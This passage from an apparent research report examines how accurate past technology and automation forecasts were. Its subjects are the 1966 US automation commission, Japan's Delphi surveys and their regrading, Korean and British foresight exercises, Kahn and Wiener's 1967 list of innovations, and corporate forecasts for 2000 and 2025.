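Unemployment fell from about 5.0 percent when Johnson signed the law to 3.8 percent when the commission reported, and the commission called this the "best evidence" for its view. Congress had cut taxes in early 1964, and the war in Vietnam then added military spending and took young men out of the job market. The war can't explain the whole fall, because unemployment had already fallen to 4.4 percent by July 1965, when Johnson announced the main increase in troops. But the boom had several causes, so it is a weak test of any one of them.

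Data on who found work are better evidence. If machines had made poorly educated workers unemployable, extra demand should have produced a shortage of skilled workers and left the less educated unemployed. But the commission found that unemployment among people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent in 1965, while the rate for college graduates barely changed, from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which education affects a person's place, and employers start with the most attractive applicants and go further back when demand rises.

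This reasoning would have been just as sound in 1961, when unemployment was 7 percent, but it would have persuaded fewer people. The boom made the commission's case look proven and hid its weakest point, the assumption that governments could keep demand high without serious inflation. The boom also ended the public argument about automation. According to The American Interest, Americans had largely stopped debating automation by the time it began to eliminate large numbers of factory jobs, after the recession of 1973–74.

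### What later writers made of it

Most later writers think the commission was right about the 1960s. Conversable Economist wrote in 2014 that many economists could still accept most of its analysis, though they would pay more attention to inequality. The commission focused on whether people would have jobs and said much less about what those jobs would pay. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) concluded from the previous four decades that rising productivity does not guarantee gains for the typical worker. The committee's worry about who would receive the wealth from machines has therefore held up better than its forecast of mass unemployment. The American Interest also finds that the committee's prediction of rising output and disappearing jobs partly fits American manufacturing, although trade and outsourcing caused many of the job losses.

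The AI boom has revived interest in both documents. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) cites the committee's memorandum as a failed prediction, because computers created new industries and employment grew. In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, Pethokoukis (2026) suggests that the episode may hold a lesson for people who worry about automation now. The newsletter Free Systems also treats the memorandum as a cautionary tale, but adds that this time "really could be different".

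The argument that automation could break from past trends is as old as the report. In 1966, The New York Review of Books asked its readers to imagine a commission on the employment of horses, meeting in 1907. The number of American horses had risen since records began, their working hours were falling and they were eating better. The commission would have expected these trends to continue, and might have recommended more spending to keep every horse at work. But no amount of spending could have saved the horses' jobs once cars, trucks and tractors replaced them.

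As the fable shows, the commission's argument that more spending creates jobs holds only if sellers need people to produce what customers want. Machines in the 1960s could do only a limited range of tasks, so extra demand still meant hiring. If machines could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, extra demand would mean buying more machines. The advocacy group ARI (2025) similarly says that most economists expect manageable changes because they reason from historical patterns, while leading AI developers expect systems that could outperform people at virtually all tasks, perhaps as soon as 2027. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings* (2026), from a task force run with the chip maker Nvidia, also says that AI "is not mere automation" and that its effects on work are still unpredictable.

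People have made such claims before, and Conversable Economist is wary of them because they often look less plausible a few years later. But the 1966 report can't settle whether they are right, because the commission limited its forecast to ten years and wrote that it could not know whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone. The forecast was correct for that decade, but anyone who cites it against fears about more general machines is relying on a claim the commission declined to make.

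A new panel, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, is now taking up the question, led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former House speaker Paul Ryan. Like the 1966 commission, it brings together business, labour, academia and government. The 1966 commission had a single projection for 1975, but the new one plans to prepare policies for "multiple possible AI futures".

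## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971 and their British and Korean counterparts

The 1966 commission made one set of forecasts for one decade and then disbanded. The Japanese government, by contrast, published a Delphi survey on the future of science and technology in 1971 and has run another about every five years since, each looking roughly 30 years ahead. Since the early 1990s it has also asked experts to grade the old surveys. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, calls Japan the only country with an unbroken series of this kind. The first five surveys contain 4,320 forecasts, about ten times as many as Mullins graded.

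### What the surveys asked

Committees of specialists write the topics, each a short description of a development, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". In two rounds, other experts rate each topic's importance and estimate when it will happen, and the median date becomes the official forecast. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of the tenth survey moved only about a fifth of the median dates, usually by two or three years and usually later.

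The surveys grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in the fifth survey in 1992, when 2,385 people replied. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government body, took over the surveys with that edition. The twelfth and latest has about 836 topics and covers the years to 2055, according to NISTEP's 2024 invitation to take part.

Each topic concerns one of four stages: scientific explanation, development, practical use or widespread use. This is a clear improvement on RAND's 1964 questionnaire, which often left experts to guess whether a date meant the first machine or general use.

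Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, traces the surveys to a period when Japan was catching up with richer countries and its government wanted to give industry a shared long-term vision. A questionnaire also let experts settle their differences without open confrontation. Elsewhere, forecasting fell out of favour in the 1970s because forecasters had failed to foresee the oil shock. Japan, with few natural resources, took the shock as a reason to keep its forecasts up to date.

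### How the panels graded old topics

NISTEP had the 1971 survey graded as part of its work on the 1992 one, and each later round extended the grading to one more past survey. For the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve panels divided up all the topics from the 1971 to 1992 surveys. Panel members discussed each topic and agreed on one of three grades: fully realized, partly realized or not realized. They also chose a reason for each failure.

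The middle grade covers both unfinished technologies and badly worded questions. A topic gets it if only part of what it described has happened, or if all of it has happened on one reading of the wording but not on another.

The panels did not compare forecast years with actual years because, as Yokoo explains, the actual year is often hard to establish. That is a fair reason, since machine translation, for example, has many possible arrival dates, but it means the grades provide very little information about when technologies arrived.

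### Taking the 70 percent apart

The panels judged that about 70 percent of the topics had come true at least in part. Cuhls gives rates of 69, 68, 73 and 66 percent for the first four surveys. Yokoo takes the overall rate as a sign that the surveys are reasonably reliable.

The results look different when full and partial successes are separated. The Institute for Future Engineering, a research body that has long worked on the surveys with NISTEP, separated them in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The study compared the surveys using grades from 17 or 18 years after each was published.

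| Survey | Topics | Graded | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting each survey by its number of topics gives 18 percent of topics fully realized and 53 percent partly realized, so three-quarters of the successes at this age were partial. The share of topics fully realized fell with each successive survey, from 28 percent to 10 percent.

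Some of the partial successes were unfinished. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realized topics rises as a survey ages, while the share of failures stays at about 30 percent. A topic that has partly come true after 17 years therefore has a fair chance of coming true in full later, while one that has failed completely will probably remain unrealized. This supports giving partial successes some credit, though less than the full credit they receive in the headline figure.

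The fall from 28 to 10 percent is harder to explain. One possibility is that the questions got harder. Topics that the experts expected within about ten years made up 24 percent of the 1971 survey and only 2 percent of the 1992 one. If this change explained the whole fall, the success rates for near topics (*s*) and all other topics (*r*) would have to satisfy two equations:

0.242*s* + 0.758*r* = 28 (the 1971 survey)

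0.017*s* + 0.983*r* = 10 (the 1992 survey)

Solving for the rates at which topics came true in full gives about 89 percent for the near topics and 9 percent for the others. But the 1977 survey had the largest share of near topics, 32 percent, and at those rates 34 percent of its topics should have come true in full, while the panels' figure was 21 percent. Harder questions probably explain some of the decline, but they can't explain all of it.

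Another change the Institute points to is the rise in topics about widespread use, from 19 percent of the 1971 survey to between 25 and 31 percent of the later ones. Such topics depend on social conditions as well as engineering, and panels find them hard to grade, so many end up as "partly realized". The Institute also defends the quality of the 1992 survey, because the few topics that had fully come true had high importance ratings, whereas many of the most important topics from 1971 had failed.

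Japan's progress may matter too. In 1971 its experts could look at what American and European laboratories were doing and estimate when Japan would do the same. By 1992 Japan led the world in several industries, and its experts had fewer examples to follow. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is right, the later surveys are the better guide to forecasts about AI, because no country is far enough ahead in AI to show the others what comes next.

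### How consistent were the graders?

The grades for the 1977 survey cast doubt on the grading. In 1994 the panels found that 84 percent of its topics had come true at least in part. Cuhls's figure for the same survey is 68 percent, which must date from 2004 or later because it belongs to a set that includes the 1987 survey, first graded in 2004. Technologies seldom disappear once they exist, so either the later panel was much stricter or the two sources counted differently. In both cases, a realization rate from this series could be 15 points higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the forecasts.

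Two traffic control forecasts show the same problem on a smaller scale. The 1971 survey forecast a traffic control system for cities of more than a million people. The 1982 survey forecast much the same system, centred on cars, in wide use in cities of more than half a million. The second forecast looks harder to satisfy, but the 2009 panels rated it partly realized and the first not realized.

### Computing came through, transport did not

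Yokoo found that the forecasts' success varied by field. Counting partial successes, those on health, medicine, the life sciences, the environment and safety did well. Computing and communications had a high share of full successes, and even some topics there that the experts had thought unimportant came true. Forecasts on transport and energy did badly.

The experts foresaw online services particularly well. In 1971 they expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Experts in the 1987 survey expected a nationwide exchange for second-hand goods in 1994, and those in the 1992 survey expected members of the public to share a virtual space over a network in 2005. The surveys described much of what people would do with the internet, though none of them used the word "internet".

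The reasons for failure differ by field, which helps to explain the pattern. Technical problems were the most common reason overall and accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. In transport, energy, construction and space, cost mattered about as much as technical problems, and sometimes more. Whether a forecast about software comes true depends mostly on whether the software works, while a forecast about roads or power stations also depends on somebody paying to replace what is already there.

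Many communications topics went unrealized because better alternatives emerged. Yokoo's original Japanese article (2010) attributes around 30 percent of the unrealized communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to this cause. For example, the experts expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to link almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Their forecast of electronic newspapers sent by broadcast failed in much the same way as RAND's forecast of newspapers by facsimile.

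Some of these verdicts now look less convincing. The 1977 survey forecast that people would program computers by voice by 1996, and the panels blamed the forecast's failure on low demand. People can now describe a program aloud and have an AI system write it. The demand may have existed all along, but earlier computers couldn't turn spoken requests into programs.

Cuhls objects to counting realizations because a government may read a forecast, decide that the technology is a bad idea and stop supporting it. The forecast is then graded as a failure even though the survey was useful. This may be true of some topics, but it doesn't explain the many that failed for technical reasons. As an example of influence on policy, Cuhls notes that in 1972, after the first survey, government ministries signalled to Japanese companies that they should bet on the fax machine. If forecasts like this came true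 because the government acted on them, the realization rate overstates how well the experts could predict.

### Always fifteen years away

The surveys repeat many of their questions, so they show how forecasts change as the predicted date approaches. For example, the experts kept pushing back the dates they predicted for controlling city traffic and for preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer from one part of the body to another.

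| Survey | Forecast year, traffic control | Forecast year, preventing metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1983 | not asked |
| 1977 | 1996 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1997 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 1998 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2003 | 2007 or 2011 |

In the 21 years between the first and fifth surveys, the forecast date for traffic control moved 20 years later. The surveys always put a way to stop metastasis about 15 to 20 years away. The ninth survey, published in 2010, gave 2023 for a suitable drug and 2032 for its general use. Where the table has two dates, the topic appeared in both the medical and life-science sections of the survey, and the answers differed by three or four years.

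An expert who says "fifteen years" every time has probably not worked out the remaining steps. The answer seems to mean that the goal is plausible but nobody yet knows how to reach it. Such a date should carry little weight in a plan, even when hundreds of experts agree on it. A planner with only the 1977 survey could not have distinguished this sort of date from a well-founded one.

For solar cells, the target changed as well as the forecast date. The 1971 survey forecast materials that would convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and this came true. Later surveys forecast the same efficiency for large cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap material that manufacturers can lay down in thin films. The forecast date slipped from 1998 to 2004, and the forecast had still not come true in 2009. Ordinary panels made of crystalline silicon have since passed 20 percent.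 The experts correctly expected cheap and efficient solar power but named the wrong material, so a grader who follows the wording has to record a failure.

Repeated topics also distort the overall score, because a topic that appears in five surveys counts as five successes if it happens and five failures if it doesn't. The 4,320 forecasts therefore contain much less independent evidence than 4,320 forecasts on separate topics would.

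### The topics that came early

Some forecasts were too pessimistic. When the panels graded each survey after about 20 years, 20 to 30 percent of the topics forecast for after the grading date had already come true, at least in part. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics had dates after 2009, and the panels judged that 29 of them had happened by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two had.

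Yokoo concludes that experts in the life sciences tend to assume that everything will take a long time. She also blames the Delphi method, because a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Her best example is cloning. In 1971 the experts forecast that scientists would clone laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from such a cell, in February 1997. In the sixth survey, just before that announcement, the median forecast for practical cloning of livestock from body cells was 2015. One cloned sheep was not yet a practical technique, but American companies were selling cloned cattle within a decade. The 1971 experts had come closer, despite making their forecast 26 years earlier. In her Japanese article, Yokoo warns against giving them too much credit and reads their date as little more than a belief that cloning would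 be possible in the long run.

The panels judged that thirteen topics from the 1992 survey were achieved more than five years earlier than forecast. They include a direct interface between brain and computer (forecast for 2020), space tourism (2016) and "artificial intelligence technology" that mimics the brain's thought process (2017). If the panels are right, the survey was too pessimistic about some of its most ambitious topics, whereas the usual worry is that technology forecasts are too optimistic.

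But all thirteen were only partly realized. One of them, forecast for 2016, was a worldwide effort that would bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The planet was still warming in 2009, when the panel judged the forecasts, so it is hard to see what the panel credited. The AI topic is nearly as doubtful. Researchers had built artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on brain cells, decades before 1992, so on a generous reading the forecast had partly come true before the survey. If a grader required a system that could reason about most subjects, the forecast came true in the early or mid-2020s, at least several years late. A grader who required the system to think the way a brain does might say that it still hasn't come true. Because the result depends so much on the standard used, the panel's label is weak evidence of how well the experts of 1992 understood AI.

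### How AI dropped off the list

The surveys' coverage of AI rose and fell with its popularity. For their 2025 paper on AI forecasts in the Delphi surveys, NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the full archive for topics containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 122, none from before 1987.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
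| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The early topics included a workstation that would do a secretary's job, a teaching system with the knowledge of an experienced teacher, and an AI that would predict social trends without questionnaires. Respondents to the 1987 questionnaire gave the workstation an importance score of 61 and the AI for predicting social trends a 36. The 1987 and 1992 surveys also included AI that mimics the brain's thinking, but later surveys did not. By 2005 the only AI topic left was a chip that could understand emotions.

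Committees choose the topics a few years before a survey comes out, so Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. The search misses topics about robots or translation that don't use either term, so the true decline may have been less steep. The survey published in 2010 had no topic that mentioned AI by name, two years before a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom.

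This omission can't lower the 2010 survey's realization rate, because the rate covers only technologies that the committee included. Yokoo acknowledges that important technologies may be missing from the surveys. For anyone who relies on the surveys to warn of a sudden advance, the omission is more serious than a forecast date that is off by ten years.

### The 2022 regrading

NISTEP later commissioned a new grading of 1,596 topics from the Institute for Future Engineering (*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2022). Of these, 1,065 came from the seventh survey, published in 2001, and 384 had appeared only in the sixth. The other 147 came from the fifth survey and had failed in the 2009 grading. The subtitle of Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues' *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* indicates that the sixth survey looked ahead to 2025, so nearly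 all of its period had passed by the time of the new grading.

The new method relied less on a committee's memory. Researchers first gave each topic a provisional grade and looked for press releases, news reports and other public evidence. Where they found nothing decisive, they surveyed NISTEP's network of experts online. Specialists with forecasting experience then settled the remaining cases and checked the earlier grades. The researchers could also answer "unknown", which was not one of the three grades used in 2009.

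The regraders also removed much of the repetition. If a topic appeared in both the sixth and seventh surveys, they graded it once, using the higher target if the seventh had raised it. The 2009 panels had rejected 32 percent of the fifth survey's 1,149 topics, or about 370. Only 147 of these needed separate treatment in 2022, which suggests that more than half had reappeared in a later survey.

About 70 percent of the topics had come true fully or in part. This matches the earlier result but is slightly more impressive, because including the 147 topics that had failed before could only lower the figure. If all 147 had failed again, the rate for the other topics would be about 77 percent. *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023) is NISTEP's full report on the exercise.

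The agreement between the two gradings is some evidence that the 70 percent was not just the result of lenient grading by committees. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had done the regrading. NISTEP runs the surveys and paid for the regrading, and the Institute has helped to run the surveys.

### Britain and the experts' incentives

Britain ran a large Delphi survey in 1994 as part of its Technology Foresight Programme, which the government set up to help choose research priorities. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the programme's expert estimates.

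A survey that guides research spending can tempt experts to game it by shading their answers to suit their interests. Funders will probably favour technologies that look both important and close, and the people who know most about a technology often depend on grants to develop it. They face no penalty for predicting too early a date, since nobody will reclaim the grant fifteen years later.

Gaming is difficult to prove, because an expert who sincerely believes in a technology can give the same forecast as one who exaggerates for gain. People tend to choose a field because they believe in it, so specialists might be too optimistic even if no money were at stake. Showing experts how much too early their past forecasts were might reduce sincere optimism, but it wouldn't stop gaming. The anonymity of a Delphi survey doesn't stop it either, because it also protects respondents who have something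 to gain.

However, the Japanese life-science topics suggest that some experts are too cautious, even after allowing for lenient grading. Enthusiasm and gaming therefore do not lead to early dates in every field.

### Korea's 72 percent

South Korea began its own series in 1993–94 with a Delphi survey in which experts forecast the progress of 1,174 technologies over the next 20 years. They expected 1,109 of the technologies to exist by 2010. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015) reports that 470 of these had been fully realized and 331 partly realized, and counts both toward an "accuracy rate" of 72.2 percent. This too is a self-assessment, since Choi and Choi work at KISTEP, the state institute that conducts the surveys.

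The total is close to Japan's, but 42 percent of the Korean topics were full successes, compared with 10 percent of the Japanese topics from 1992 at a similar age. Part of the gap arises because the Korean graders left out the 65 topics that were not yet due, while the Japanese panels graded everything. Korea was also trying to catch up, as Japan had been in 1971, and it is easier to forecast a technology that already exists abroad. Two years before the first Korean survey appeared, the government had launched a research programme to bring the country up to the level of the G7 economies. The Korean graders may also have been more generous with the top grade.

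Technical difficulty was the largest obstacle in Korea, at 33 percent, followed by poor economic prospects at 16 percent and a lack of research funding at 12 percent. Korean graders, like those in Japan, used "partly realized" for both ambiguous topics and incomplete technologies.

Few other governments have checked their forecasts even this far. Hong and Kim, in a Korean conference paper on re-evaluating promising technologies, write that many countries pick technologies for the future but seldom evaluate the results. Another Korean paper, *Development of post-evaluation model for future and emerging technology item reflecting environmental changes*, proposes that specialists judge not only whether a technology has arrived but also whether its potential has grown or shrunk since the forecast. That would help officials decide what to fund next, but it would not show whether the original date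 was accurate.

Korea's figures allow a rough test of the forecast dates, because all 1,109 dates had passed by the end of 2010. If the experts gave each technology an even chance of success by its date, at least half of the technologies, about 555, should have existed by then. The experts look too optimistic if only the 470 full successes are counted, but too cautious if the 331 partial successes are included, for a total of 801.

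## Corporate and think-tank forecasts for 2000 and 2025

Like governments, companies wanted forecasts of when automation would arrive, and they often got them from think tanks, consultants and industry bodies. These groups asked far fewer people than the national surveys did and seldom checked the results. The best-studied example is a list from 1967.

### A hundred innovations for 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute think tank in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century.

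In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the forecasts on the list. The grades were 1 (remarkable and came true), 2 (good and came true), 3 (not yet), 4 (wrong) and 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. The experts gave their best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

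The averages can mislead because the scale mixes two questions: whether something happened and how impressive the prediction was. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is 2 and it passes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that, strictly speaking, grades like these should not be averaged, but doubts that averaging them changed the overall result much.

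A second grading suggests that he is right. Hines, the futurist who graded his own forecasts for 2025, also graded Kahn and Wiener's list and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Together that is 74 percent, about the same as the Japanese and Korean surveys, which counted partial successes. Much of the list's poor reputation therefore comes from graders who gave no partial credit.

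Kahn and Wiener's confidence is harder to defend. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". The book came out of a project chaired by Daniel Bell, the sociologist on the 1966 automation commission. According to American Scientist's *2025* (1998), Bell said the project was meant to sketch "alternative futures" rather than predict one. On that view, treating the list as 100 confident predictions would be unfair.

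Muehlhauser finds evidence against this defence later in the book, where Kahn and Wiener list 25 "less likely" possibilities and call them "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17 and 83 percent. If the first 100 innovations were all likelier than these 25, each had a chance above 83 percent, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 successes.

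Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which a "great likelihood" could be as low as 65 percent. If Kahn and Wiener gave 90 of the innovations a 65 percent chance and the other ten no chance, they would still have expected 58 or 59 successes, more than either grading found. They were overconfident on both readings, but only the first makes them much worse than ordinary people answering general knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

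Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on their less likely list and human hibernation on their very likely one. They were right to be less sure of AI, but a range of 17 to 83 percent would have been little help to anyone planning for it.

### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computing and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about half. His explanation is that in 1967 anyone could see that computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. A forecaster could ask what people would do with a much cheaper computer and expect it to become available, whereas the forecast of human hibernation had no similar trend to support it.

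The Japanese surveys also did well in computing, though US defence studies of old forecasts offer a larger test of whether computing forecasts are generally more accurate. But some of the forecasts behind Albright's 80 percent may have been easy. Many large companies already had computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" was a fairly safe forecast. Muehlhauser points out that nobody at the time asked other experts how likely the 100 innovations were, so it is impossible to tell which forecasts showed foresight and which were obvious.

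Falling costs make a forecast safer when cost is the main obstacle, but the same trend misled engineers who forecast the automatic factory.

### The factory under a central computer

Around 1970 CIRP, an international body of production engineering researchers, ran a Delphi survey on the future of manufacturing. M. Eugene Merchant, of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, published the results in CIRP's annals in 1971 (cited in the British *NEL/MTIRA Technological Forecast for the Computer Control of Machine Tools*). He summarised them for computer scientists in "The future of CAM systems", a paper on computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) from a May 1975 conference in Anaheim, California (listed in dblp's *AFIPS NCC 1975*).

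The experts reached good agreement on 94 forecasts, and 24 of these pointed to a fully automatic factory well before 2000. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes the three that Merchant considered most important.

| Forecast | Median date | True by then? | True by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that automates and optimises every step in making a part, in wide use | 1980 | no | partly |
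| Complete plants automated and optimised under a central computer | 1985 | no | partly |
| Over half of new machine tools built into computer-controlled systems | 1990 | almost certainly not | probably not |

The first forecast required wide use. *Computer-Aided Manufacturing Advances Predicted* (American Machinist, 2006) reports that in 1981 a committee reviewing the US Air Force's manufacturing programme called computer-aided manufacturing a "virtual monopoly" of very large corporations. *Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1989) reports that even in 1983 only about 5 percent of American machine tools were numerically controlled, meaning they followed coded instructions from a tape or computer. Software that plans how to cut a part is now common, but people still make many of the decisions.

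One working plant would have been enough to fulfill the second forecast. The best candidate in the 1980s was a factory at Fuji, in Japan, where the robot maker Fanuc ran some machine tools unattended. Ayres explains that this was possible only because the parts did not require an accuracy finer than 0.002 inches, people tested each program many times first, and workers set up the tools and fixtures by hand. Since about 2001 Fanuc has run robot factories unattended for weeks at a time, so a generous grader could say that the forecast came true about 16 years late, though without the central computer it predicted. Baudin points out that smaller computers were already replacing mainframes on the factory floor in 1975, when Merchant presented the forecast.

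The third forecast seemed at first to be coming true. A flexible manufacturing system links several machine tools with automatic parts handling, all under computer control. In early 1985 there were about 250 such systems in the world, 46 of them in the United States. European officials estimated that 40 percent of investment in numerically controlled tools was going into these systems or into smaller groups of linked machines. In Finland, 20 percent of numerically controlled tools were sold for flexible systems. Ayres concluded that industry was somewhat ahead of the forecast in a similar American Delphi survey, which was 15 percent of new machine tools by 1987 and 50 percent by 1990.

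His comparison uses the wrong total. The forecasts covered all new machine tools, and in 1983 only a third of those bought in the United States were numerically controlled. Twenty to 40 percent of that third is about 7 to 13 percent of all new machine tools. Even if every new machine tool had been numerically controlled by 1990, a 40 percent share would still have fallen short of half. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different countries and years, but it is far below half.

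### Cheap computers were not enough

The engineers had good reasons to expect rapid change. An early study by Merchant had found that a part spent only 5 percent of its time in the factory on a machine, and was being cut for only 30 percent of that, or 1.5 percent of the total. The engineers expected enormous savings from computers that could schedule the work and move the parts, and computers did become cheaper as expected. By the late 1980s a $1,500 microcomputer easily outperformed a minicomputer that had cost $30,000 in 1974.

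Ayres thought the obstacle was the machinist's skill. One tool can last four times as long as another from the same batch, and a machinist notices trouble from the colour of the metal chips, the sound of the cutter or the smell of hot oil. When a factory started making a new part, each of the sixth to fifteenth copies typically still had a 20 percent chance of being defective, and a machinist had to find out why. Even with cheap computers, nobody knew how to put this knowledge into a program.

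Merchant later blamed management as well. In *Manufacturing*, Merchant, Dornfeld and Wright (2005) describe a "long, frustrating struggle" in which only a few pioneering companies at first got the full benefit. They say companies in the 1970s and 1980s concentrated on the technology and neglected the people who had to work with it. The two explanations fit together, since a system that still needs skilled workers will do badly if its designers plan as though it doesn't.

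Ayres warned that market forecasts for automation had been "consistently overoptimistic", and he correctly expected that people would not be able to instruct machines in ordinary language until well after 2000. He also doubted that machine tools would soon replace skilled machinists, since computers could not yet beat the best chess players. Factories still employ machinists, even though a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

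Yet he thought it "quite clear" that direct manufacturing labour would become insignificant by the 2010s or 2020s, and American factories still had more than eight million production workers in 2025. He also expected automation to bring production back to rich countries, because wages would matter less. Instead, much of it moved to China over the next two decades. Many companies found it simpler to cut costs with cheap labour abroad than with automatic factories.

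The 1969 Delphi survey was also over-optimistic. Its own contributors said so only eight years later, when David Kreling questioned them for *Should we trust the oracle?*. Their verdict doesn't show how late the typical forecast was, so it can't be used to correct other forecast dates.

### A best guess for 2025

In the 1990s the futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines ran a three-year project for 18 large organisations on how science and technology would change the world by 2025. The resulting book, *2025*, is written as a history looking back from that year. Because the sponsors insisted on a best guess, the team wrote down 83 "highly probable" assumptions about 2025, and later added 24 it considered slightly less probable.

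In his 2009 grading, Hines rated 71 of the 107 as on track, eight as coming soon, four as already happening and 24 as needing a boost. More than a dozen fellow futurists graded the list less generously, averaging 3.4 out of 5 to his 4.1. They gave higher marks than he did only in the automation and computing category.

Hines compared his 66 percent "on track" figure with a result from Edward Cornish, the former editor of *The Futurist*, who had found that 23 of 34 forecasts from 1967, or 68 percent, were right. Hines took the two figures as a sign that futurists are more accurate than people assume. But Cornish counted only forecasts that had come true, and most of those Hines counted were ones he still expected to come true, since only four of the 107 had happened by 2009.

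The deadline has now passed. The table grades twelve of the main statements on automation and computing as of the end of 2025.

| Statement about 2025 | Hines, 2009 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide broadband network | already happening | true |
| Telecommunications and computing fully merged | already happening | true |
| Translation works for many practical vocabularies | on track | true |
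| Phone calls effectively free in the US and Europe* | on track | true |
| AI assists professionals and other workers, does routine tasks, checks software and teaches* | on track | true |
| Robots commonplace in factories, farming, building, mining and elsewhere | on track | partly |
| Online surveys and voting universal in rich countries | on track | partly |
| Virtual reality commonplace in training, recreation and design | on track | partly |
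| Expert systems lead to machines that match or surpass human learning | needs a boost | partly |
| Totally automated factories common | needs a boost | false |
| Interactive vehicle-highway systems widespread | needs a boost | false |
| 40 percent of the workforce works outside the traditional office* | on track | false |

*From the list of slightly less probable statements.

Five of the twelve forecasts came true, or 42 percent, and counting the four partial successes raises the figure to 75 percent. Other graders might grade a few forecasts differently. Online surveys are widespread and Estonia lets citizens vote online in national elections, but most rich countries don't. Robots are common in factories and warehouses but rare on building sites.

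Hines's interim grades were informative but too optimistic. Of the seven statements he rated on track, three came true and three partly came true. None of the three he thought needed a boost came fully true.

The successful forecasts were mostly about software and communications, while the clearest failures depended on rebuilding factories or roads. Yokoo found the same division in the Japanese surveys. In 2009 Hines attributed the slow progress towards automatic factories to cheap labour in emerging markets, and noted that spending on highways was "not a political winner".

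The forecast about offices failed for a different reason. By 2020 millions of people had the equipment to work from home, and during the pandemic nearly 40 percent of Americans did so. Then many employers called their staff back, and by 2025 the share was between a fifth and a quarter. The forecast was also poorly worded, because most people have never worked in an office, so taken literally it was already true when the team made it. It makes sense as a prediction only when read with the previous sentence, which says that going to work "will be history" for many people.

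The statement about AI at work is the most impressive of the twelve. It describes fairly accurately how people were using AI in 2025, including to check software and to teach. Yet the team rated it less probable, while rating it highly probable that automatic factories would be common. The team also expected machine learning to come from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, but the advances came from neural networks trained on large amounts of data. A sponsor who invested in expert systems because of the forecast would have backed the wrong technology.

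### The forecasts that stayed private

These cases are a small and unusual sample of what companies commissioned. Hines explains that forecasts often belong to the client, so the futurists who made them cannot publish them. Futurists also have little reason to revisit old forecasts, because clients act on a forecast, or ignore it, soon after receiving it. *Using Delphi to Forecast in New Technology Industries* (1992) also identifies confidentiality as a particular problem when companies base forecasts on their executives' judgement.

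A few internal forecasts later became public. *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971), a Delphi study, survives among the papers of IBM's Future System project, an abandoned plan to replace the company's mainframe computers. It warned that a forecast of something desirable tends to fulfil itself. This is a particular problem when a company forecasts its own products, because it can decide to build what it predicted.

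Whether anyone later checks even a published forecast can depend on luck. Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* checked an early report by Coates from the same project because a local journalist had put the press release in a desk drawer in 1994 and recently came across it.

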